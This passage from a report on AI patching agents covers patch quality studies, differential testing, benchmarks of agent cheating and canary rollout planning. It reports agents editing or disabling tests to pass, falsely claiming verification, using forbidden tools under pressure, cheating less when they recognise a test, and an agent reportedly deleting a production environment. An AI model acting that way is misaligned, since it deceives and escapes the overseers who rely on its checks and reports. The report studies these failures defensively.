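Raising the budget from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's success rate only from 59.2% to 61.5%. There were 67 tasks that no agent solved within the standard budget. A manual review found that 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed the full set of checks had left part of the flaw's cause in place.

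### Silencing the crash

Shen and colleagues use a flaw in mruby, a compact version of the Ruby programming language, to show how an agent can stop an attack without fixing its cause. When a Ruby program calls a function with 14 or fewer arguments (the values the function will work on), mruby's compiler passes them separately. If there are 15 or more, it should pack them into a list and pass the list.

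For one kind of call, the compiler used the wrong threshold and passed 15 arguments separately instead of packing them into a list. Given a count of 15, the part of mruby that runs the program treated the first argument as the packed list and read memory that it shouldn't have. The crash happened there, although the mistake was in the compiler.

The developers corrected the threshold. The agent instead added a check at the point of the crash that stopped mruby if the first value wasn't a list. This blocked the proof-of-concept input, but similar calls that used other parts of the code could still read the wrong memory. If the first argument was a list, the new check passed, and mruby treated that list as the complete set of arguments. The program then gave a wrong answer without an error message.

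Half of Codex's 81 faulty patches added a check near the crash that covered only some of the ways to reach the flaw. Two other agents wrote patches that stopped the flaw but damaged the program. Claude Code rewrote a loop in a library that reads 3D models, which prevented the memory error but changed the number of surfaces in the model. Buttercup, another AI Cyber Challenge system, fixed a flaw in a network-monitoring program by deleting the whole feature that contained it.

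A less common mistake was for the agent to block the harmful input with a condition so broad that it also blocked valid inputs.

One way to find incomplete patches is to attack them. *P2Patch* (2026) describes a system that tries to get around each accepted patch. On 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs, it got past an accepted patch in 41% of runs. Using each successful attack to improve the patch helped, but many attack routes remained open in a separate set of tests.

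### Patches that passed every automatic check

Human reviewers found a similar problem in the AI Cyber Challenge. After the final, Zhang and colleagues ran two agents on the 63 planted flaws, providing an input that triggered each flaw. They kept the patches that built correctly, stopped the attack and passed the project's functional tests, and two experts checked these by hand. The experts judged 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches wrong (38%), and 26 of 57 from a simpler agent called MultiRetrieval (46%).

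Some of these patches would have caused trouble only in certain circumstances. An archive library should have checked that links between files didn't lead outside the folder where it was unpacking the archive. Its patch also rewrote relative links as fixed locations, so they could break if someone later moved the folder. Another patch made an image library show the wrong colours at the edges of a picture. A third limited how many times a loop could run but didn't fix the mistake that made it run forever.

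The best of the finalists' own systems did better. About 16% of the patches that Atlantis, the winning system, submitted in the competition were wrong, as were about 21% of Buttercup's. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's own report, suggests a higher error rate for Atlantis, 26%. The team submitted patches that seemed to work for 42 flaws, but the organisers inspected them and awarded points for only 31. The two rates may differ because the team counted flaws while Zhang and colleagues counted submissions.

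The team Shellphish submitted 11 patches, and all were correct. Its system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch, which may have helped. But 11 is a small number, and the system may have submitted only the patches it rated most likely to be correct.

People want to automate the review because it takes so much expert time. Claude Code's patches cost about $120 in model fees, but checking them took a week of expert work. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes expert review as usually reliable but too slow for modern backlogs.

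Developers wrote the existing tests before anyone knew about the flaw, so those tests miss these errors. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) gives an example from PHP, whose range function produces a sequence of values between two limits. The function crashed if one limit was a number and the other an empty list. One possible patch rejects any mixture of types. It stops the crash and passes all of PHP's older tests, but it also rejects a number paired with text that contains a number, which PHP allows. Only a test that the developers added with their own fix reveals the mistake.

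Le and colleagues collected tests of this kind for 112 flaws in C, C++, Go and Rust programs. They found that AI-written patches often stopped the attack but still failed the developers' new tests, and newer models did only slightly better. An operator can't use such tests to judge a new patch unless someone has worked out how the fixed program should behave.

Agents also struggle with recent, complicated flaws. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious vulnerabilities disclosed between March and May 2026, including Copy Fail. Few of the patches closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing what the program did. The researchers had chosen flaws with complex fixes and relied mainly on the same two models to grade the patches, so the result is weak evidence about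 the average patch. Their case study of AI's limitations, which covers two patches from Patch the Planet, also shows that human review before release doesn't guarantee a good patch.

### Using the vulnerable program as a reference

Shen and colleagues could test behaviour thoroughly because they had a correct patch for every task. A team repairing a new flaw has only the old program to compare with, but *DEEPDIFF* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) shows that even a vulnerable program can be a useful reference. A good patch should change only what happens when someone triggers the flaw. Differential testing checks this by running the old and new versions on the same inputs. If they treat a harmless input differently, a developer should find out why.

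One example comes from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. A function converts a name into a number and uses it as a position in a table. The function never checks whether the number is too large, so an attacker can choose a name that makes the program write outside the table. The developers' patch adds the missing check.

A faulty patch adds a similar check but treats a return value of zero as a failure, when zero means the conversion succeeded. It therefore rejects every name that converts correctly, including the attacker's.

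| Input | Vulnerable program | Developers' patch | Faulty patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's name | Crashes | Rejects it | Rejects it |
| Valid name | Creates a file | Creates a file | Rejects it |

The faulty patch builds and stops the attack. It also passes the project's tests, without any agent having to tamper with them, because none of them checks that a valid name still creates a file. Running a single valid name through both versions would have shown the difference.

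The hard part is finding harmless inputs that reach the patched code. Sarker and Lahiri's system, DeepDiff, uses Claude Opus 4.6 to read both versions of the program and suggest inputs that the two versions might treat differently. It discards any input that crashes the old version, then runs the rest on both and compares the values that the affected function writes to memory. If the values differ, developers receive the input and a record of what each version did.

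To test DeepDiff, Sarker and Lahiri assembled 630 patches for 118 memory flaws in 40 projects. Of these, 134 were correct: they were the developers' own patches or equivalent to them. The researchers made the other 496 by corrupting developers' patches, for example by reversing a condition or moving a limit by one. They excluded 245 of these because they failed to stop the original attack, which left 251 faulty patches.

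Running harmless inputs through the patched program and watching only for crashes or build failures caught 6% of the faulty patches. Comparing the two versions' behaviour on the same inputs caught 64%, but also wrongly flagged 18% of the correct patches.

| Method | Faulty patches caught | Correct patches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Compare both versions on altered attack inputs, without AI | 10% | 6% |
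| Compare both versions on inputs suggested by AI | 64% | 18% |
| As above, but require clear evidence of a visible change | 62% | 13% |
| AI reads the code and runs nothing | 79% | 19% |
| As above, but require at least 12 suggested inputs | 16% | 0% |

The AI caught the largest number of faulty patches when it only read the code. But when Sarker and Lahiri ran 2,898 of its harmless inputs, only 65% produced a measurable difference. Some of the rest may have been mistakes, and others may have caused changes that the comparison couldn't detect. An input shown to change the program's behaviour is also easier for a developer to act on than an AI's opinion of the code.

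The value of these detection rates depends on how many patches are faulty. Suppose an agent writes 100 patches that stop the original attack and 40 of them are faulty, which is close to Codex's rate in PatchBench. With 64% detection and 18% false alarms, the comparison would flag about 26 faulty patches and 11 good ones. About 63 would pass, and 14 of those would be faulty. The share of faulty patches would fall from 40% to 23%, still far too high to install them without further checks. If only ten of the 100 were faulty, the comparison would catch about six, but reviewers would also have to examine 16 good patches.

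### When a patch is supposed to change behaviour

Some of the false alarms come from changes that the developers intended. In another OpenSC flaw, the unpatched program kept running after certain errors that did no visible harm, and the official patch made it stop and report them. DeepDiff correctly detects this difference but can't determine whether the developers intended it. Sarker and Lahiri attribute only 29% of the false alarms to weaknesses in the comparison itself.

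The mruby flaw is even harder for this method because the old program silently gave a wrong answer when the first argument was a list. The agent's patch left that answer unchanged, while the developers' patch corrected it, so a comparison with the old program on such an input would pass the bad patch and flag the good one. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the vulnerable program is a weaker reference for this reason. DeepDiff also doesn't search for new ways to trigger the flaw, so it can't replace testing with variants of the attack.

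The libfold volunteers would call the rejection of the blood analyser's files an intended change, but the hospital would call it a regression. The hospital could discover it by running both versions of libfold on a day's worth of its own saved files, without a reference patch or any help from AI.

Some patching agents already use the method. CodeMender's checks include differential testing and a tool that compares the original code with the modified version, according to The Decoder's *Google's CodeMender is designed to automatically find and fix security flaws*. The published studies don't show how many of CodeMender's faulty patches these checks catch.

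### How far the results apply

PatchBench and DeepDiff cover only C and C++ programs, and most of the flaws they cover are memory errors that automatic tools can detect. A flaw that lets one patient read another's records might never cause a crash, so neither system could test a patch for it in the same way. The studies of Java, Go and Rust programs suggest that the problem isn't confined to C and C++, but those studies are smaller or less detailed.

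The choice of tasks also affects the results. PatchBench deliberately leaves out flaws that an agent can fix at the point of the crash, so agents would probably do better on a typical set of flaws. Sarker and Lahiri made their faulty patches by changing details of good ones, so DeepDiff may be better or worse at catching the mistakes that AI agents make.

Newer models should write better patches. In PatchBench, replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.6 Sol in the same agent raised the share of fully successful patches from 42.3% to 58.2%, although the share that stopped the original attack barely changed. Google has since released Gemini 4 Carbon to vetted defenders. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*, reports that the model scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, but this can't be compared with PatchBench's results.

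Li and Paxson estimated that about 11% of security fixes were faulty, which is far below the failure rates in PatchBench, but these figures don't show that AI agents write worse patches than people do. Li and Paxson's estimate covers only fixes that developers had already accepted and faults that somebody later corrected, while Shen and colleagues searched for faults in unreviewed patches for unusually difficult flaws. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same flaws and check all the patches in the same way.

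None of these studies measures how often AI-written patches cause failures in real use. The numbers of accepted patches from Google and Trail of Bits don't measure this either, since a project can accept a patch and discover a fault later. Researchers could search the projects' histories for corrections, as Li and Paxson did, but corrections can take months to appear, and projects merged the first Patch the Planet fixes only in June 2026.

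## Do AI agents cut checks when they are pressed?

People often cut tests when time is short, partly because they fear missing a deadline. AI agents can also leave patches poorly tested, even though they have no careers to protect and don't get tired. An agent may never run a check, because nobody asked for it or because the agent had no way to run it. It may also run the check, fail it, and then alter or disable it to report success. Clearer instructions and a better test environment can largely fix missing checks. Tampering is harder to prevent, because the agent already has the information that the check matters.

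### Checks that never ran

An agent's standing instructions may affect how much it tests. *PhysCodeGym* (2026) asked coding agents to rebuild moving scenes as simulations, and looked closely at two of the tasks. Every agent received the same request to build, verify and refine the scene. The built-in instructions of OpenAI's Codex also encourage testing, while those the researchers captured from Claude Code stressed honest reporting of failed tests and skipped steps. The researchers suggest this difference may help explain why the agents' scores differed, though two tasks are too few to establish that.

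Instructions don't help if the agent has nothing realistic to test on. In *GameSWE* (2026), agents changed the code of video games without being able to run the games. They checked their work with text searches, syntax checks and mock-ups based on their own assumptions. Of 1,050 attempts, 617 failed. Agents submitted their work as complete in 70% of the failed attempts, and in at least 31% of the failed attempts their final message said that the checks had passed or that they had verified the work. Many of those messages may have been accurate, since the checks had little to do with the game.

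A patching agent without a copy of the hospital's laboratory system would have the same problem. It could make its own compressed files and confirm that libfold unpacks them, but none would have the blood analyser's odd lengths.

Even when an agent runs its own tests, they are weak evidence that its code works. *FeatureArc* (2026) had agents add features to programs in stages, then ran hidden tests after each stage. When an agent's last run of its own tests had passed, the hidden tests passed only 52.7% of the time. Within the same task and stage, the hidden tests passed 52.9% of the time when the agent's own tests had passed and 47.9% when they had failed, a difference of only five percentage points.

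### Tests that a correct program must fail

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured cheating by giving agents tests that contradicted the written specification. In one task, the correct answer for a certain input was 2, but the altered test required 3. The researchers told the agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. A correct program would fail the altered tests, so the researchers counted every pass as cheating.

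GPT-5 was given coding tasks whose tests had been altered in two ways. "One-off" tasks had one wrong expected answer, while "conflicting" tasks had an extra test that contradicted an existing one. Some tasks came from SWE-bench, which involves repairs to large software projects and is more like patching than the short, self-contained problems in LiveCodeBench. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

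Those scores belong to models from 2025, but Zhong and colleagues also found that the working conditions made a large difference.

| Change in conditions (conflicting tasks) | GPT-5's cheating before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, short problems | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions, large projects | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and call a human, large projects | 54% | 9% |

The results varied between models. OpenAI's o3 still cheated on 33% of the short problems under the strictest instructions, and the option to call a human had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Letting agents resubmit after a failed test raised the average success rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised cheating on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. Telling agents to keep trying until every test passes may therefore encourage cheating when a test is wrong.

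### Deadlines and forbidden shortcuts

ImpossibleBench gave agents an impossible test but no deadline. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) applied deadlines and five other kinds of pressure, such as financial losses and scarce resources. They gave 12 models 5,874 simulated tasks, each with a safe tool and a forbidden one that could also finish the job. The instructions named the forbidden tool and described the harm it would do. The safe tool always returned an error, and the model learned that the error wasn't its fault.

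The researchers then sent up to 12 increasingly urgent messages. In the time-pressure tasks, the deadline shrank from more than six months to under an hour, and the senders became more senior. Across all six kinds of pressure, the average share of tasks in which a model used the forbidden tool rose from 18.6% to 46.9%. For o3 it rose from 2.2% to 10.5%, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro from 37.1% to 79.0%. A low rate without pressure did not reliably predict a low rate under pressure, since Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 3.7% to 77.8%.

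Part of the increase may come from the test's design. The baseline covers one round, while the full test covers up to 13, and a model is counted if it uses the forbidden tool in any round. A model with a constant 4% chance of using it per round would score 4% at the baseline and 41% after 13 rounds, even if pressure had no effect. Some models made more than 90% of their forbidden calls immediately after a pressure message, which suggests the messages mattered, though a neutral reminder might have had some of the same effect.

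The safe tool was also broken. An agent that gives up on a tool that never works might still wait six hours for a regression test to finish.

When Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tools harmless names but kept the warnings, average use also rose, from 46.9% to 64.2%. If this applies to patching, agents would use an emergency option called "fast track" more often than one called "skip regression tests".

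No published experiment appears to have tested whether a deadline makes agents skip or game checks while patching software. PropensityBench includes cybersecurity tasks but doesn't test this, and PatchBench varied the agents' spending limit, not their time. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) is the closest experiment with a real time limit. It had three coding agents write tests. With 60 seconds, on average only 10.5% of their Java tests and 5.5% of their Python tests passed, and longer limits improved the results sharply. The researchers concluded that agents often ran out of time to check and repair their work, which means a short limit can remove checks even when agents don't game them.

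A direct experiment would give agents the same flaws to patch and separately vary the deadline in the instructions and the time the agents actually have. It would record which required checks each agent ran, which it altered and whether its final report was true.

### What has changed since 2025

A report found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely than earlier models to cheat on complex tasks, according to *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 6 December 2026).

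Anthropic's system cards, its reports on each model's abilities and risks, show a similar trend. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the April 2026 card, Claude Mythos Preview gamed 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, or 20.0% when instructed not to. Both rates were lower than those of all earlier models, but 20.0% is still high given the explicit instructions.

Models have also become more honest about unfinished work. Digital Applied (2026) reports on a test in which models summarised a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 6.0% for Claude Mythos 5. However, Mythos 5 was more likely to call a real bug a design decision than to flag it. Such mislabelling would be a serious problem for an approver who sees only the agent's summary of a patch.

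Progress has been uneven. Anthropic's September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model falsely claims to have finished work less often than previous models. But it accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does, so it might be easier to persuade that somebody has approved skipping a test. Anthropic's monitoring also caught the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Later that month, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) described that model as much less likely to exceed its boundaries or take hard-to-reverse actions.

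The results for the newest Claude model, Fable 5.2, are harder to interpret. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested it on tasks designed to tempt models into cheating. It cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But in one task, adding a sentence that described the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating from 34% to 7%. The same sentence had almost no effect on Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 also misstated what some of its solutions did, so the grader's cheating flags on them looked like false alarms at first. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

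If a model cheats less when it recognises a test, laboratory scores will understate how often it cheats in real work. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic found signs that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for the newest model, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But the system card gives little or no estimate of how much that awareness changed the model's behaviour.

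Some apparent cheating comes from vague rules. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment that asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to demonstrate its own ability at chess. The model used a chess program in all 20 games and never disclosed it. When Hoang defined "own ability" as the model's own reasoning, it did not use the program in any of five games. A patching agent also needs a precise list of required tests, because "test the patch" can be read in many ways. However the chess instruction is read, though, the model should have disclosed that it used the program.

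OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### The outage at Amazon

The best-known production incident attributed to a coding agent is a failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in mid-December 2025. The Financial Times reported it in 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder summarised that report, and Amazon published a rebuttal. The incident did not involve a gamed test, and nobody has reported that the agent was working to a deadline.

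| | Press account | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | A 13-hour interruption to a system that customers use | A brief interruption to one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions |
| Cause | Amazon's coding agent Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" | User error: a misconfigured role gave too much access, as could happen with any tool |
| A second incident | Involved another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer | The claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false" |

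The accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon disputes that AI was the cause, but does not deny in its rebuttal that Kiro made the change. Amazon also told the newspaper that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", according to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, a repost of the article. So there may have been a second incident outside AWS.

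In the same repost, employees said the AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that neither change needed a second person's approval. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, a safeguard that was missing whether or not AI was to blame.

Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that managers had set a goal of 80% weekly use of Kiro, which is pressure to use the tool rather than to hurry. It also mentions a more serious 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025, which Amazon blamed on a bug in its automation software. Two incidents are too few to show whether agents cause more outages than engineers with the same permissions would.

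### Who controls the tests

The agent that writes a patch should not be able to edit or waive the tests that check it. The simplest safeguard is to let the agent read the tests but not change them, and to run the original copies on a machine it can't alter. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, read-only tests preserved the agents' performance on ordinary tasks. They worked especially well against Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing tests. But read-only tests can't stop an agent from writing code that passes only the cases it can see.

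Hiding the tests from agents cut cheating to nearly zero, but it also lowered their performance on ordinary tasks. *Building to the Test* (2026) found that when agents building a software library had the tests, they passed them with a throwaway demonstration and left the library unused or missing. Without the tests, they built too little of the library.

A sensible compromise is to show the agent the project's existing regression tests and hold back others, such as variants of the attack and the hospital's saved blood-analyser files. Somebody else then has to write and maintain the hidden tests. The agent will also need more attempts if it learns only that a hidden test failed, but giving it the details would reveal the test.

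Sometimes a test is wrong. Suppose an old libfold test expects a file with an incorrect length to unpack, but the security fix deliberately rejects such files. As in ImpossibleBench, the agent can't pass the test without weakening the fix or cheating. It should stop and report the conflict, and a maintainer should decide whether to change the test. If this happens on a Saturday during a three-day deadline, a maintainer has to be on call to make that decision.

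A second AI system could review the patch faster, but it wouldn't be a full substitute. The AI monitors that Zhong and colleagues tried caught 86–89% of the cheating on short problems, but only 42–65% on large projects. If an agent cheated on ten patches and the monitor caught 60% of them, four would get through. A reviewer based on the same model may also share the mistaken assumptions of the agent that wrote the patch, much as CrowdStrike's validator shared the wrong definition of the rules it was checking.

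## How should an autonomous patching agent pace its checks?

A patching agent that can't alter its own tests still needs a rule for how long to run them and how quickly to install the patch afterwards. Operators can base that rule on a calendar, on a deadline set by risk, or on the results of the checks.

### Calendar, deadline or passed checks

The hospital might patch on a fixed schedule, such as every other Tuesday, when staff are at work and users expect the interruption. But a patch released on a random day then waits a week on average, even if attackers are already using the flaw.

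Deadlines set by risk avoid this, and both CISA's new directive and guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) use them. According to The Stack's *NCSC vuln management guide details why to update by default*, the NCSC suggests installing ordinary updates within five days for internet-facing software and within a week for operating systems and applications.

The shortest period in FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) is 12 hours, for companies with the strictest class of certificate and flaws with the highest potential impact that attackers could probably exploit over the internet. A partial mitigation is enough if it lowers the flaw's impact rating. But FedRAMP expects companies to fix flaws in CISA's KEV catalogue permanently by CISA's due date, even if a mitigation has already removed nearly all the risk. A FedRAMP notice in June allowed exceptions only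 for valid technical reasons. An agent can therefore use a partial mitigation, such as a filter, to gain testing time for most flaws, but usually not for those in the KEV catalogue.

A deadline doesn't determine which checks come before it. Under the third approach, a patch moves to more machines as soon as it has passed its checks. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a system at Uber that continuously monitors each new feature, alerts developers if performance gets worse, and decides when to expand the rollout. This lets healthy features spread quickly while stopping faulty ones early. However, a service with few users may take weeks to produce enough data.

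Microsoft uses both checks and minimum waiting times when it deploys changes to its cloud service, Azure. According to Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment practices*, central policies set the health signals and waiting times ("bake times") for each stage, so the developers of a change can't shorten the waits.

A patching agent should use all three approaches. It should move a patch forward when checks pass, can start routine work on a calendar, and should ask for help as a deadline approaches. It must never treat an expired deadline as a passed test. If a regression test is still running near the end of the three days, the agent should put a mitigation in place and ask a person what to do. This recommendation is a judgement, since nobody appears to have compared the three approaches on security patches.

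### Planning ahead and automating

Souppaya and Scarfone think it isn't feasible to work out the best response to each new vulnerability from scratch, so they recommend sorting machines into maintenance groups in advance and writing a plan for each group. The plans cover routine patching, emergency patching, emergency mitigation, and machines that staff can't patch. An agent patching a hospital's laboratory system overnight could then look up the system's plan instead of guessing how much the hospital depends on it.

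They also warn that postponing routine patches makes emergencies harder to handle, because a new patch may require several older ones. An agent that keeps up with routine work will have less to install and test when an urgent patch arrives.

British advice in 2026 strongly favours automation. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" by automating updates where possible and updating internet-facing systems first. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* adds that the agency makes exceptions for safety-critical systems and recommends automatic "hot patching".

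Hot patching, also called live patching, changes a program in memory while it runs, so nobody has to restart the machine. NHS Digital said in an alert that Microsoft would turn it on by default for eligible Windows devices from May 2026. Hot patching removes the wait for a convenient time to restart and the risk that a system won't come back up afterwards, as reportedly happened at the NSA. But it doesn't make the new code more likely to be correct, and a faulty hot patch reaches users sooner.

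### How many canaries are enough?

Google's *Canarying Releases* treats a canary as an experiment, in which engineers compare the changed machines with the rest, called the control group.

Suppose a patch breaks a share q of all machines. If the agent picks n canaries at random, the chance that at least one of them breaks is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3/q.

| Share of machines that break | Canaries for a 95% chance of seeing it | Broken machines if all 10,000 get the patch |
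|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1,000 |
| 3% | 99 | 300 |
| 1% | 299 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10 |

A group of 100 machines is therefore enough to reveal a fault that affects 3% of machines, but a group of about 3,000 is needed for a fault that affects one in 1,000. An operator with 500 machines could patch all of them and still have only a 39% chance of seeing the rarer fault. The fault would also do that operator less damage, since it would break half a machine on average.

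Some faults appear only after a while, like the restarts that followed Intel's processor update. To catch them, how long the agent watches patched machines matters as well as how many it watches. If a fault causes one restart a day per 1,000 machines, the agent needs about 3,000 machine-days of observation, or two months with 50 canary machines.

The formula assumes that the canaries are a random sample. If an operator tests only on new laptops, adding more of them won't reveal a fault that affects only ten-year-old servers. Microsoft follows its Azure canaries with a pilot phase that covers more types of hardware. A patching agent should likewise include at least one machine of each configuration and choose the rest at random.

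It also assumes that someone recognises the fault, which is hard if healthy machines sometimes fail in the same way. Suppose 1% of servers restart unexpectedly on a normal day and a bad patch raises this to 2%. Among 100 canaries, the expected number of restarts rises from one to two, and an alarm set at four would catch the bad patch only about 14% of the time. Among 1,000 canaries, the expected number rises from 10 to 20, and an alarm set at 16 would catch it about 84% of the time. That alarm would also stop about 5% of good patches.

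The error rate for the whole service can hide a fault in the canary group. In Google's example, a canary group with 5% of the traffic fails 20% of its requests, but the overall error rate is only 1%. The agent therefore has to measure the canaries separately. It should also compare them with the control group over the same hours, because if it compared Monday's results with Sunday's, it could mistake the effects of the start of the working week for a fault.

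The more often an agent checks a patch, the more likely it is to get a false alarm. If it runs a new test every hour, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 64% chance of at least one in 20 hours. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes a method from Netflix that lets engineers monitor continuously and stop a release automatically while keeping the total false-alarm rate below a chosen limit.

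Google keeps the tool that evaluates canaries separate from the tool that installs changes, for much the same reason that a patching agent shouldn't judge its own patch. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) reports that the evaluation tool handles hundreds of thousands of changes a day and needs at least five minutes of data for each. The tool also learns what is normal from past rollouts, so if staff keep retrying a dangerous change, it eventually treats the bad behaviour as normal. A person will probably give up after a few attempts, but an agent could keep trying for hours, so the operator should limit retries.

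Canaries will still miss many faults. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley report that the navigation company Waze estimates canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that users notice. One writer works for Waze and the other for Google Cloud, which promotes the technique, so the estimate may be generous.

### Why waiting longer misses some faults

A soak reveals a fault only if the conditions that trigger it occur during the soak. If a payroll job runs once every 30 days, a three-day soak has a 10% chance of including it. Adding canaries doesn't help, because the job runs on the same date on all of them.

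Microsoft sets its bake times to cover different kinds of load, since office workers come online in the morning and gamers in the evening. A full day is therefore a sensible minimum for patches that aren't urgent. Google advises running a canary for at least as long as the job it performs, so the hospital's nightly archive of four million files needs an overnight canary. But the defect behind Microsoft's November email outage stayed hidden through more than three months of daily peaks, so finding defects that depend on rare combinations of conditions requires a different approach.

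Engineers can create those conditions deliberately, for example by generating artificial traffic. This traffic exercises much of the code but doesn't reproduce the stored data and history of a live system well. Google warns that artificial traffic on a billing system could charge real credit cards.

Copying live traffic is more realistic. Each request goes to both the normal system and a patched copy, and engineers discard the copy's answers or compare them with the real ones. This works less well if the two systems share stored data, because one can affect the other's results.

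The hospital could run the payroll job on a copy of the system with its clock moved forward. A company could test heavy load by sending a few canaries more than their normal share of traffic at the busiest hour, with other servers ready to take over. Azure's engineers deliberately cause failures in their canary regions, and a load test can do the same by switching off some servers.

### A proposed cadence

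The table is a proposal for a company with 10,000 servers. "Urgent" covers flaws that attackers are using and those with a three-day deadline. "Soon" means a 14-day deadline, and "routine" covers everything else. E means a study or detailed incident report supports the step, and J means the step is a judgement. Official advice alone counts as J, because it doesn't show what happened when people followed it.

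| | Urgent | Soon | Routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks never waived | Patch is genuine (J); original attack and variants fail (E); regression tests (E); old and new versions agree on saved inputs (E); rollback works (J) | Same as urgent, plus peak-load test (E) | Same as soon, plus month-end jobs (J) |
| Checks that may follow installation | Peak-load test, month-end jobs, long search for new attack variants (J) | Month-end jobs, long search for new attack variants (J) | Long search for new attack variants (J) |
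| Use of canaries | Yes (E) | Yes (E) | Yes (E) |
| Canary size and soak time | 100 for 30 minutes, 1,000 for 90 minutes, 3,000 for two hours (J) | 100 for one day, 1,000 for three days (J) | 100 for three days, 1,000 for two weeks (J) |
| Automatic rollback | More crashes or failed requests than the control group (E), until 3,000 servers have the patch (J) | Same comparison (E), or clearly slower responses (E) | Same as soon (E), or any unexplained change in output (J) |
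| Limit on simultaneous changes | One per service; at most 5% of servers restarting (J) | One per service; at most 5% restarting (J) | One per service; at most 2% restarting (J) |
| When a person must approve | Before patching more than 1,000 servers, or skipping a step (J) | Before patching more than 1,000 servers (J) | After any failed check (J) |

There is better evidence for the types of check than for the specific numbers. The PatchBench results are a good reason to test variants of an attack and compare program behaviour, and canaries would almost certainly have limited the CrowdStrike crash. But no experiment shows that 30 minutes is better than 20 or 60. *Best practices for configuring canary*, the guide for the widely used release tool Spinnaker, offers its pass marks only as starting points that each operator has to adjust.

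The limit of one change per service follows Google's advice to run one canary at a time. If two changes run at once, a fault in one can distort the results of the other. The cap on restarts keeps enough servers running to carry the traffic, and should be lower for a service that is already short of capacity.

Three further rules, all based on judgement, apply at every level. A person approves any patch that staff can't undo and any patch for equipment that could injure someone. The agent gets two attempts at a failed check before it must ask for help. It also can't change its own limits. *From Assistance to Agency* (2026) warns that small extensions of an agent's authority can each seem reasonable but together move control of releases from people to agents.

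Within a stage, the agent should run quick checks first, because if one fails, it can skip the rest. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* describes an agent that does this after every edit. It builds the program, repeats the original attack and then runs the existing tests, using any failure to guide its next edit. It has up to 150 turns and stops at the first patch that passes all three checks. Stopping at that point is risky, since about a third of the Codex patches that passed similar checks in PatchBench were faulty. If the agent wrote the patch itself, someone who knows the code should also review it before the first canary.

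The agent should confirm within an hour of installing a patch that programs have restarted with the new code, then check again the next day and every week after that. This timing is also a judgement. FedRAMP expects companies with its strictest certificate to check a representative sample of machines daily, and everything likely to drift from its intended settings at least every seven days. Souppaya and Scarfone also recommend watching for unusual behaviour, in case the patch itself was malicious.

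### An urgent patch on 10,000 servers

Suppose a company runs libfold on 10,000 public web servers. The volunteers release the patch at 9 a.m. on a Tuesday, and attackers are already using the flaw.

| Hours after release | What happens | Servers patched by the end | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | The agent confirms that the patch is genuine and lists the affected servers | 0 | J |
| 0–1 | It puts a filter on 100 servers, watches for ten minutes, then extends it to the rest | 0 | Staged rollout E, timing J |
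| 1–3 | It runs the attack variants, regression tests and saved files in parallel | 0 | Checks E, time limit J |
| 1–3 | It practises the rollback on a test machine | 0 | J |
| 3–3.5 | It patches 100 servers, including every configuration | 100 | Canary E, size and timing J |
| 3.5–5 | It patches 900 more, and an engineer reviews the results | 1,000 | Canary E, size, timing and review J |
| 5–7 | It patches 2,000 more and watches them through the afternoon peak | 3,000 | Canary E, size and timing J |
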